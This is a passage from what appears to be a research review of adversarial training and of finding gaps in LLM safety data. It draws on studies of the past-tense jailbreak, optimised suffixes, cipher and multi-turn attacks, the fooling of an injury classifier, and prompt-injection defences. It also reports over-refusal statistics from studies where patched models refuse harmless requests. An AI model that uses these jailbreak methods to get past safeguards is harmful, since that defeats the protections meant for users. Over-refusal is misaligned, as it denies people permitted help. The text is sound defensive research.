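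DABUF finds harmful examples more readily than missing ones because it can only rank what is in the training set. If the safety data has no refusals of past-tense requests, DABUF has no such refusals to rank. The examples that most support a harmful past-tense answer might be ordinary history questions with detailed answers, and removing them would make the model less helpful without closing the gap.

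A developer could instead use the missing refusal as the target and check whether any training example strongly supports it. Low scores for every example would suggest a gap. But refusals often share the same wording, so their gradients may be similar even when the requests differ, and the scores could be high despite a gap. Pan and colleagues did not test this use. Gradient similarity can also rank examples that are not yet in the training set, but someone has to think of those examples first.

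### What an attack could add

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | What an attack could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage | A sparse autoencoder and descriptions of its features | Missing combinations of covered features | Combinations that make the model fail |
| Counts and audits | The data and a list of categories | Categories that nobody listed | Evidence that a rare category matters |
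| Model-graded coverage | The data, a grader and a list of subgoals | Subgoals that nobody named | Failures outside the list |
| Comparison with the model's own answers | Harmful requests paired with refusals | Failures on other kinds of request | New kinds of request |
| Gradient similarity | The weights, the data and a target answer | Examples that don't exist | Unsafe answers to trace |

Much of what is in the last column requires only testing the model, not computing gradients. For example, rewording requests was enough to show that the training data needed separate examples for conditionals but not for statements. Developers can also sample varied prompts from a text generator, as some forms of adversarial training do.

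Gradient-based attacks are more promising for finding missing combinations of features. An autoencoder with 65,000 features has about two billion pairs of features, too many to write examples for. A developer could run successful attacks through the autoencoder and list the pairs that appear in them but not in any safety example or in random suffixes of the same length. If a remaining pair matched something people might write, such as a harmful request written in cipher, the developer could add examples of it. Those examples would then need to work better than an equal number written for single missing features, which can be found without an attack.

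## Using saliency to decide which new examples to write

Once developers know that a model fails on some kind of input, someone has to write new examples of it. Saliency scores could help by showing the writer which words most affect the model's output. The closest test of this idea was a 2022 project in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a tool to show writers these scores, then retrained a model on the examples they wrote with it.

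### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used the simple task of continuing a story without injuring any of the characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier rejected the fourth sentence if it introduced an injury or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries. An injury that got past the classifier represented a catastrophe, so the team cared more about rare failures than about average accuracy.

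The classifier had 304 million parameters. Its first training set consisted of 166,210 story fragments, 10% of them with an injury. The team then collected adversarial examples in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote fragments by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these fragments, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This produced 12,514 examples.
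3. Contractors rewrote fragments with the help of the new tool. This produced 4,904 examples.

Human labellers found an injury in 46%, 21% and 62% of these examples respectively. Each time the team added adversarial examples, it removed as many ordinary ones, so every classifier trained on the same number of fragments.

The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient norm and suggested replacements for any token a contractor clicked on. A language model proposed words that fitted the context, and the tool sorted them by how much they lowered the classifier's score. This resembles how a suffix optimiser shortlists tokens and then tests them, except that a person chose the edits and made sure the text still described an injury.

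In one recorded rewrite, a fragment about a search for survivors among many bodies started with a score of 0.67. The writer edited it using suggested words, which lowered the score to 0.066. The writer then changed the text by hand on two occasions, and the score rose to 0.11 the first time and 0.072 the second. After each change, using suggested words lowered it to below 0.006. The writer submitted the fragment after 23 minutes with a score of 0.002.

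### How much harder the classifier became to fool

The team timed contractors as they attacked the original classifier and the one trained on all three rounds. The table gives the average minutes per failure found, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

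The tool cut the time contractors needed to fool the original classifier by about a third, and the retrained one by about two fifths. Retraining roughly doubled the time needed, with or without the tool. A contractor with the tool could still fool the retrained classifier in under half an hour.

Training repaired some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier classifiers, and the examples that fooled it also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often.

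It did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. In a test on 100,033 random fragments, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

Contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence that only hints at an earlier death, but more serious failures remained. After the paper appeared, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

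### The team's later assessment

The team later said that its first public account had been too positive. The team had never tested the highlighting separately from the word suggestions, so nobody knows how much of the time saved was due to the gradient. In the recorded rewrite, the suggestions produced the large drops in score, which is some reason to credit them, but the rewrite does not show whether the highlights guided the writer to the right places.

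The classifier had also failed to fit the adversarial examples. With a cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples as safe, although most of them contained an injury. In use, the filter could still catch many of them because its cut-off was only about 0.2%. A small rise in an example's score was enough for the filter to reject it, even if the classifier had learned little about why it was injurious.

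The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attack data. Contractors reused simple tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. The labels would have encouraged this shortcut, since 62% of tool-assisted training examples contained an injury, compared with 10% of ordinary ones. A classifier could lower its loss by flagging stilted text full of unusual words more readily. That would slow down contractors who kept writing such text, but it would not help the classifier catch injuries described in ordinary prose.

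The team thought more frequent updates would have forced contractors to find new tactics. It also blamed its instructions for the many borderline cases, because contractors had to push the score as low as possible and got no reward for describing a worse injury.

These results do not rule out the general approach, because the classifier was small and had only about 6,400 human-written adversarial examples to learn from. Some failures probably occurred because it could not understand an implied injury, which a larger model might recognise without new data. The team did not consider the project a clear negative result for adversarial training.

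### Highlights without word suggestions

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested highlighting on its own by asking people to edit hotel reviews so that a BERT classifier changed its prediction of whether a review was genuine or fake. Participants had three minutes per review and could see how each edit affected the classifier, but they could not change what the review said about the stay. They practised on 20 reviews with one of several aids, then worked on another 10 without it. Each group had about 25 people.

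| Aid | Verdicts changed with the aid (%) | Verdicts changed without the aid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME highlights | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Highlights from a simple word-based model | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 cue words | 40.6 | 31.6 |

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of one input. The word-based model in the last two rows instead learned to reproduce BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews. Its highlights therefore reflected associations across many reviews, and the cue words were the words with the largest weights.

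Highlights from integrated gradients helped people while they were visible, so Redwood's highlights may have helped too, although Redwood used a different gradient score. But people who had practised with the integrated gradients highlights did little better than the control group once the highlights were gone. The list of cue words was the only aid that clearly helped people change more verdicts afterwards.

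To write varied examples that repair a classifier's weakness, the writer needs to know the general pattern behind it, not just which words to change to fool the classifier on one text. A list of words that affect many verdicts is closer to such a pattern, and the researchers obtained theirs without using BERT's gradients.

### Whether the failures point to thin data

An earlier project, *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), checked whether model failures that people found using highlights involved subjects that were rare in the training data. The researchers recruited question writers for Quizbowl, a competition in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The writers saw a model's top five guesses, with highlights on the words behind its prediction. The highlights came from gradient times input for a neural network, and from words that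 matched the stored text for a search-based system.

In one example, a writer began a question about Brahms by naming the archivist Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system answered correctly almost at once. The writer noticed that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaced the name with a description of his job, and the system then guessed Chopin.

The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In the first round, they targeted the search-based system, but their questions also lowered a neural network's accuracy from 54.1% to 32.4%. The new questions were no harder for people, who answered 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary ones, in a test with 60 questions of each kind.

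The answers to the new questions were nearly as common in the training data as the answers to ordinary test questions, with an average of 14.9 training questions each compared with 16.9. The wording looked about as familiar too. About 40% of the words in the new questions also appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 37% for ordinary questions.

Wallace and colleagues then examined 100 of the new questions by hand. Of these, 38% paraphrased known clues, 25% required several steps of reasoning and 26% included clues that the models had never seen. The groups could overlap. Unseen clues are a gap in the data, and paraphrases resemble the past-tense requests that refusal training misses. Counting the training examples for each answer would not reveal either problem.

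The highlights were better at showing what was common in the training data. Several writers said the interface was most useful for identifying stock clues, which recur in many questions and which the models recognised immediately. Writers who avoided those clues used less familiar wording, but they had to think of it themselves. The highlights also failed at times. One writer made a series of edits based on the neural network's highlights, but never fooled it and gave up.

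The questions written against the neural network barely affected the search-based system, so some of these weaknesses depended on the type of model. The project had no group of writers who worked without highlights, and it used the questions to test models rather than to retrain them.

### A change in attribution after safety training

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) report both attribution and safety training for recent language models. They argue that models judge requests by how they sound and neglect what would happen if someone acted on the answer. Their benchmark combines background sentences with questions to separate these two factors. For example, a trainee locksmith who asks how to pick a lock sounds harmless but wants usable instructions, while someone who admits to picking neighbours' locks sounds suspicious but may only be asking about the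 law.

The researchers did not use attribution to choose their training data. The prompts in CS-Chain-4k, their set of 4,000 examples, come from three public collections, which they filtered by length, and from 1,000 harmless requests containing alarming words, which a language model wrote for 200 topics. Another model wrote responses that reason about the consequences of each request, and a third model checked the responses for safety.

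To see what the reasoning added, the researchers also trained models on the same pool of prompts with other responses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training responses | Harmful questions answered after a harmless background (%) | Harmless questions refused after a suspicious background (%) | Requests with an optimised suffix answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.6 | 26.0 | 76.0 |
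| Answers without reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 | 43.3 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 | 36.3 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7 | 53.2 | 37.3 |

The first two columns count only cases where the model handled the same question properly with a matching background. All three kinds of training made the model much safer on harmful questions, but they also at least doubled its refusals of harmless questions with a suspicious background. But on XSTest, the model answered 70.6% of requests after training on consequences, up from 65.6% before.

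Wu and colleagues computed gradient times input only after training, for the first six tokens of each response. The model trained on consequences was the only one that gave the question clearly more positive weight than the background. They see this as a key reason their data works, though they say their analyses capture only surface-level correlations.

The other results weaken that explanation. The model trained on general safety reasoning resisted suffixes about equally well without the same shift in attribution. Attribution for the first six tokens may also reflect how a response opens. A model that has learned to begin by discussing the user's question would depend more on that question, whether or not its decision to refuse had changed. Since the prompts came from the same pool, the shift came from the responses. A developer who saw high saliency on the background before training could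 not have inferred from it that the data needed new prompts.

### Saliency as a way to choose words

In a more recent project, attribution did select material for new training examples. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, wanted to stop models that reason before answering from refusing harmless requests because of words such as "exploit". Their method works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request that the model refuses and mask one token at a time.
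2. Measure how much the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens changes. If masking a token changes it from −0.2 to −0.9, that token scores 0.7.
3. Select up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, but no more than half of the request.
4. Have GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains them, and have another model write a helpful answer.

The score doesn't reflect the direction of the change, so a word that makes refusal less likely can also rank high. The researchers compared masking with other ways of choosing the words, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

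| How the words were chosen | Harmful requests resisted (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added harmless requests | 90.2 | 48.7 |
| At random | 80.2 | 35.3 |
| Gradient saliency | 80.1 | 34.3 |
| Attention | 85.3 | 32.7 |
| Masking | 85.9 | 28.0 |

Gradient saliency did no better than random choice. Their refusal rates differed by one percentage point, or three of the 300 harmless requests in the test. Most of the drop in over-refusal came from adding harmless requests with words from harmful ones, however the researchers picked those words. Masking did better on both measures, which fits Subramanian and colleagues' finding that gradients can miss the effect of removing a whole phrase. But the comparison covers only one model, and every version resisted fewer harmful requests than standard training did.

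The complete method also improved resistance to several jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes. However, a separate component trains the model to behave the same way when it cannot attend to the chat template, so the gain may not come from the choice of words.

Developers can also write such examples without attribution, as Xue and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o turn harmful training requests into harmless ones. Before safety fine-tuning, their Llama 3 model refused 2% of loose paraphrases that left out some details of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning, it refused 45%. The shortcut therefore extended beyond exact words, so a method that selects single tokens may capture only part of it.

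Another alternative is to choose prompts by how often the model fails on them, which has beaten random choice. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had two Llama models answer each candidate prompt several times and counted the harmful answers. They then trained on the hardest prompts, mixed with harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Using the hardest half of the eligible prompts instead of a random half cut the remaining attack success rate by 35% to 50%, or about 3 percentage points. This method selects from existing prompts, so it cannot suggest a kind of request that nobody has written yet.

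Other researchers have identified words that trigger refusals but did not write new training data around them. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) found that models from the same family often react to the same words, and that words related to theft or insults rank high across families. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) used such words to correct a model's behaviour as it answers, for example by rewording the request or telling the model to ignore a word.

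These methods start from requests that a model refuses, so they suit finding words that trigger too many refusals. To close gaps that attacks exploit, a developer would need to start from successful attacks, find the words that make refusal less likely, and have someone write natural harmful requests that contain those words, each paired with a refusal. The fairest control would be an equal number of requests built around randomly chosen words from the same attacks.

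## Whether training on discovered failures protects against new ones

New examples are only worth writing if the retrained model also resists attacks that played no part in writing them. Retraining studies often report a large drop in attack success, but their test attacks range from near copies of the training examples to methods the model has never met. It helps to separate four levels of generalisation:

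1. New requests: the attack stays the same, but the harmful requests differ from those in the training data.
2. New variants: the attacker changes a detail of a known attack, such as the code that disguises the request.
3. New families: the attack works in a different way, for example by rewording requests when the training examples used optimised suffixes.
4. Adaptive attackers: the attacker looks for failures in the retrained model itself, and may know how developers patched it.

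Passing a higher level does not guarantee passing the lower ones. A model can withstand a fresh search by a familiar optimiser, which is a mild form of adaptation, and still fail when someone changes the tense of a request.

### Patching the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether fine-tuning a model to refuse past-tense versions of some harmful requests also protects it against past-tense versions of others. They split their 100 harmful requests in half and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of one half, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They varied the share of refusals in the training data by changing the number of ordinary conversations and keeping the number of refusals fixed. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests, with up to 20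 past-tense rewordings of each.

| Refusals in the training data (%) | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Past-tense attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 19,300 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 900 | 0 | 61 |

The 74% comes from the test on all 100 requests. GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded, and the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

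A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, which supports the view that the refusal data had lacked past-tense requests. But 24% of the attacks still worked after training on one mixture that included 394 refusals, while none worked after training on another mixture with the same refusals, so the balance of the data mattered as much as including the missing examples. The 24% is uncertain because it represents 12 of only 50 requests, and the figure was 10% and 38% under two other judges.

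Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried no other attack on the fine-tuned models, so their experiment provides no evidence about new families of attacks. The training and test questions were rewordings of the same kind, so a model could do well by refusing any past-tense question on a sensitive topic. Their over-refusal test would not have caught this, because it did not turn the harmless requests into questions about the past.

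Models remained vulnerable to past-tense requests after researchers showed that developers could patch the weakness. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason about the company's policies before answering, failed on 84% and 78% of past-tense requests, although many of their answers were less detailed. The filter in front of these models blocked an average of 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. Said and Sani later found the weakness in GPT-5.1. *PAST2HARM* (2026) still attributes it to safety data written mostly in the present tense, and offers its paired requests for either training or testing. A developer who trains on such a collection needs a different one to measure how well the training generalises.

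### Variants of a known attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could block an attack after seeing it succeed once. They patched the guard model that screens the chat model's prompts, without changing the chat model itself. They tested six attacks that need no gradients, including requests written in cipher and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic.

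For each attack, a language model imitated one successful prompt up to 1,000 times, aiming each imitation at a different harmful request where possible. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on these imitations and on ordinary user queries. Averaged over three chat models, the same attacks succeeded 99.6% less often on new requests, and new variants of them succeeded 93.6% less often. A variant might use a different code or hide the request in a different sort of document.

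Attacks succeeded less often when the model was trained on a wider variety of imitations. Over both test sets combined, the success rate was about 12% with no imitations and 1.3% with 1,000 per attack. When Peng and colleagues used fewer imitations, they repeated the ones they had to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement did not come from training on more text.

They also had a language model write text-matching rules for each attack. After one example per attack, these rules cut the success of the familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they worked much less well on variants. Text-matching rules can only recognise wording, and any patch that learns little beyond what an attack looks like should have roughly the same weakness. The fine-tuned guard's performance dropped less on variants, which suggests that it had learned something more general.

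The researchers chose the variants in advance rather than searching for failures in the patched guard. They warn that attackers who learn how the defence works may design attacks around it. The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, so it suits misuse that takes many attempts better than cases where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

### A different family of attack

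*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a form of adversarial training that uses the suffix optimiser GCG. A suffix that works on today's model may fail after a few more training steps, so the method has to keep searching. GCG took about 20 minutes to find one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, which made a full search at every step too slow. R2D2 instead maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model changes:

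1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. Train the model to make the attacker's target answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and also train it on ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 training steps, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

For an attacked prompt x with target answer t and refusal r, the two safety losses are

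−log(1 − P(t | x)) and −log P(r | x)

If the model gives the target answer a probability of 0.9, the first loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01, so this loss mostly concerns attacks that currently work. The whole run had 500 training steps and took 16 hours on eight GPUs. (Searching for attacks in the space of embeddings is another way to reduce the cost.)

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it comes from the same pretrained model but did not have R2D2 training. The table gives attack success rates. Contextual requests include background text, such as a profile of the person the message is meant to persuade.

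| Attack | Zephyr, standard requests (%) | R2D2, standard requests (%) | Zephyr, contextual requests (%) | R2D2, contextual requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 21.0 |
| Universal triggers | 82.5 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 | 88.7 | 36.2 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 |

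R2D2 did more than memorise old suffixes, because when the researchers ran GCG afresh on the retrained model, the attack still failed on standard requests. Universal triggers, which also come from a gradient search, failed too. The protection was weaker for contextual requests, even against GCG.

PAIR and TAP are a different kind of attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. R2D2 reduced their success on standard requests by only 12.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The HarmBench researchers concluded that adversarial training may need to include several dissimilar attacks to give general protection. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the past tense raised attack success on R2D2 from 23% to 98%. They did not test Zephyr, so it is unclear whether R2D2 gave any protection against this attack.

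The success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 83.4% to 5.2%, which may reflect protection against a new family of attacks. But ordinary refusal training might also have stopped many of these jailbreaks, because Zephyr had barely learned to refuse and answered 83% of standard harmful requests even when nobody attacked it. The comparison does not include a model trained that way.

The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues had a similar limit, since they protected less well against optimised suffixes than against prefilling attacks.

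Researchers can test for this kind of generalisation by leaving one family of attacks out of the training data at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this with four families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the family it had not seen, with no false alarms. Detecting these attacks is probably easier than refusing harmful requests, because they all have the same goal, whereas jailbreaks can ask for almost anything. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) tested refusals in models trained on plain harmful requests, using four unfamiliar attacks, including past-tense questions. Once developers add past-tense questions to the training data, those questions can no longer test generalisation.

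### The cost in over-refusal

A model that refuses everything resists every family of attack. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading attack success can be without a measure of over-refusal. Its method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the outputs of some attention heads. The paper compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 120 examples. Sixty were harmless, and the other 60 were split equally among plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The test used 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from the training data.

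| Model | Method | Attacks rejected (%) | Ordinary requests answered (%) | Harmless requests that look harmful refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 87.5 | 99.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | AttentionSwitch | 99.4 | 97.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuning | 97.1 | 10.4 | 93.6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | None | 43.2 | 99.4 | 4.0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | AttentionSwitch | 97.4 | 97.0 | 7.6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 10.8 | 96.4 |
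| Vicuna | None | 77.8 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| Vicuna | AttentionSwitch | 100.0 | 93.6 | 14.8 |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 23.6 | 89.6 |

Fine-tuning badly damaged the models, so its very good results against new attacks on the first measure are misleading. The models refused most ordinary requests, and their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell to about 24%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. AttentionSwitch avoided most of this damage, though it still nearly doubled over-refusal in Llama 3.1.

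AttentionSwitch also needed little data. With only 30 training examples, it rejected 99.6% of the attacks on Llama 3.1, 91.6% on OpenChat 3.5 and 99.8% on Vicuna. It also refused slightly fewer of the harmless requests than it did with 120 examples.

The past-tense experiment shows the trade-off in smaller steps. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful past-tense requests, each with up to 20 rewordings, and 20,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics. Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 2% to 5% would stop about 240 more of the harmful requests and refuse about 3,200 more of the harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm answering those 240 requests would do. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the 2% mixture had a better trade-off than Llama 3 8B, which had more over-refusal (19%) and slightly higher past-tense attack success (27%).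 They expected more data to improve it further.

Other studies measured the effect on ordinary use less directly. HarmBench reports that R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, but such a test contains few requests that an overly cautious model might refuse. Peng and colleagues set their guard's threshold so that it would block about as many ordinary queries as before, and refusals rose only slightly. However, the training and test queries both came from WildChat, a collection the guard had probably not seen before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with WildChat may explain part of the low refusal rate.

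### Patches that recognise the attack's style

A patched model may refuse any request that resembles the attack, even a harmless one. Ordinary over-refusal tests can miss this because few of their prompts look like attacks.

The training data often makes this shortcut available. Suppose it has 50 harmful requests with an optimised suffix, all refused, and 50 plain harmless requests, all answered. The presence of a suffix then predicts the right response as well as harm does. One can measure this with mutual information:

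I(feature; label) = H(label) − H(label | feature)

H is uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives how much uncertainty about the label the feature removes. In this example, the suffix and the harm each remove all of it, which is 1 bit. Adding suffixes to 25 of the harmless requests, and still answering them, lowers the suffix's value to 0.31 bits. Adding them to all 50 lowers it to zero, while harm still predicts the label perfectly.

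R2D2's results on contextual requests suggest that its model partly took this shortcut. It complied with 48% of the harmful requests without an attack, 21% with a GCG attack, and none with a universal trigger. Because the attacks lowered compliance, the strange text itself seems to have led to refusals. Part of the drop may be due to confusion, since triggers also lowered Zephyr's compliance from 86% to 77%. Appending similar strings to harmless requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

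Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran several controls of this kind on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. They used only harmless prompts to test two fine-tuning defences, StruQ and SecAlign, and separate guard models.

One control changed only the position of a question. The researchers put two unrelated MMLU questions in the same prompt and counted refusals of each.

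| Model | Defence | First question refused (%) | Second question refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

Injected instructions in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the defended models had apparently learned to respond less to anything that appears there. When a prompt contained five questions, a Mistral model trained with StruQ was less likely to answer each successive one.

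Another control used 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Li and colleagues report that refusals rose by 40 to 50 percentage points for both fine-tuned models and guards, but their detailed results show a rise that large for only two guards. The fine-tuned models' refusal rates were at most about 12 points higher than those of the same models without a defence, and one was slightly lower.

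Even for the guards, the attack words were only part of the cause. ProtectAI's guard refused 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% after the researchers removed them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary prompts, so the words caused most of its extra refusals. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, compared with 9.1% on ordinary prompts, so something else about the 113 prompts must have caused most of its extra refusals. A test without the removal step would have wrongly suggested that the words caused them. The researchers also report that inserting neutral technical terms of similar length did not raise refusals in the same way.

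Applying these controls to a refusal patch requires harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the attack. Suppose a patched model refuses 98% of harmful requests with a suffix, 95% of plain harmful ones and 3% of plain harmless ones, but also 90% of harmless requests with a suffix. Only the last figure shows that the model is reacting mainly to the suffix and may have no defence against an attack that looks different. The test also needs the plain harmful requests because a patch can weaken refusals elsewhere, as varied grammar did for commands in the experiment by Klerings and colleagues.

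How many users are inconvenienced when a model refuses every prompt that resembles an attack depends on the attack. Almost nobody adds a meaningless suffix to a harmless request, so refusing all prompts with such suffixes would inconvenience few users. But people often ask harmless questions about the past. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests written in a natural style therefore also needs harmless examples in that style.

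### Attackers who adapt to the patch

After a patch, an attacker can start a new search. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) built this repeated search into the training of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In each of 100 rounds, they used gradients to find new three-word triggers that made negative reviews look positive, then retrained the classifier on reviews with triggers added to the front.

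Retraining the classifier only on reviews with triggers raised its accuracy on attacked reviews to 0.49, but newly found triggers still fooled it about half the time. When the training set also included the original reviews, accuracy under attack reached only 0.33. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 0.12 to 0.48, but its table of retraining results starts at 0.03, and the 0.12 matches a separate attack experiment.

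Accuracy without triggers stayed about the same, at 0.84 compared with 0.82 before. But both measures cover only negative reviews, so a classifier that had become more likely to call any review negative would improve on both. Measuring accuracy on positive reviews would show whether the classifier now mislabels more of them, which would be the counterpart of over-refusal.

Arockiaraj and colleagues infer that the original weakness came from the data, not the model. They draw on an earlier method called inoculation, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a few examples from a difficult test set. If the model then does well on the rest of the set, its original training data probably lacked such examples. If it does not, the weakness may lie in the model. The repeated searches complicate this inference, because accuracy recovered only partly, to 0.49, after 100 rounds, and a shift towards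 negative labels could account for some of that recovery.

Results with language models vary. Li and Liu (2025) found in *Logit-Gap Steering* that after one fine-tuning run on known suffixes, held-out and newly found suffixes still often worked on a 0.5-billion-parameter model but almost never on a 7-billion-parameter one. According to *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an attacker model trained to find failures kept a high success rate even after safety training on its earlier successes. Contractors also still found attacks that worked on Redwood's retrained classifier, though each one took them about twice as long.

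Persistence also helps attackers when a patch leaves a small failure rate. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1.3% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.013)ⁿ

which is about 23% for 20 attempts and 73% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder to get answered than others, but a low average rate on a fixed test set can still hide a high rate for someone who keeps trying.

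Other kinds of defence have done poorly against attackers who know about them. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke many of these defences, including some of the strongest, within hours of release. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with this knowledge got past most existing guardrails.

Developers seem to have published little about retraining their own models on attacks found by automated search. One exception is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns injected instructions rather than refusals of harmful requests. It describes adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini and an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks. For other defences, it reports results against fixed and adaptive attacks separately. Comparing the two can show how much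 of a defence's apparent benefit is lost when the attacker adapts to it.

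## Training on attacks compared with training on a wider range of prompts

R2D2 made a model resist new suffixes but left it vulnerable to requests reworded in ordinary language. Developers could improve on this by searching more thoroughly around the harmful requests they already have, or by training on more kinds of request. Hu and colleagues argue that most adversarial training does only the first, and they tested a method that does both.

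### Searching in embedding space

Adversarial training alternates between an inner search, which looks for the change to the input that does the current model the most damage, and an outer update, which adjusts the weights to withstand that change. The search is slow when it has to find real tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the embeddings directly instead, a method they call continuous adversarial training (CAT). For a harmful request x, the search starts from δ = 0 and repeats this step ten times:

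δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log P(harmful answer | x + δ) )

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient with respect to δ into +1, −1 or 0. If the gradient at one token is (3, −1) and α is 0.01, the step adds (0.01, −0.01) to the token's embedding and raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by about 0.04. No embedding may move further than ε, which was between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding.

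The outer update then changes the weights to lower

log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The last term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. Suppose the model, given the perturbed request, assigns a probability of 0.5 to the harmful answer and 0.01 to the refusal. The first two terms then add up to about 3.9. If the two probabilities were swapped, the sum would be about −3.9.

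Each search takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

A perturbed embedding doesn't match any real text, so it isn't obvious that this training should help against text attacks. As a check, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model in a similar way but without the search, and it became no more robust. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, though their p-value implies that they compared only about four models.

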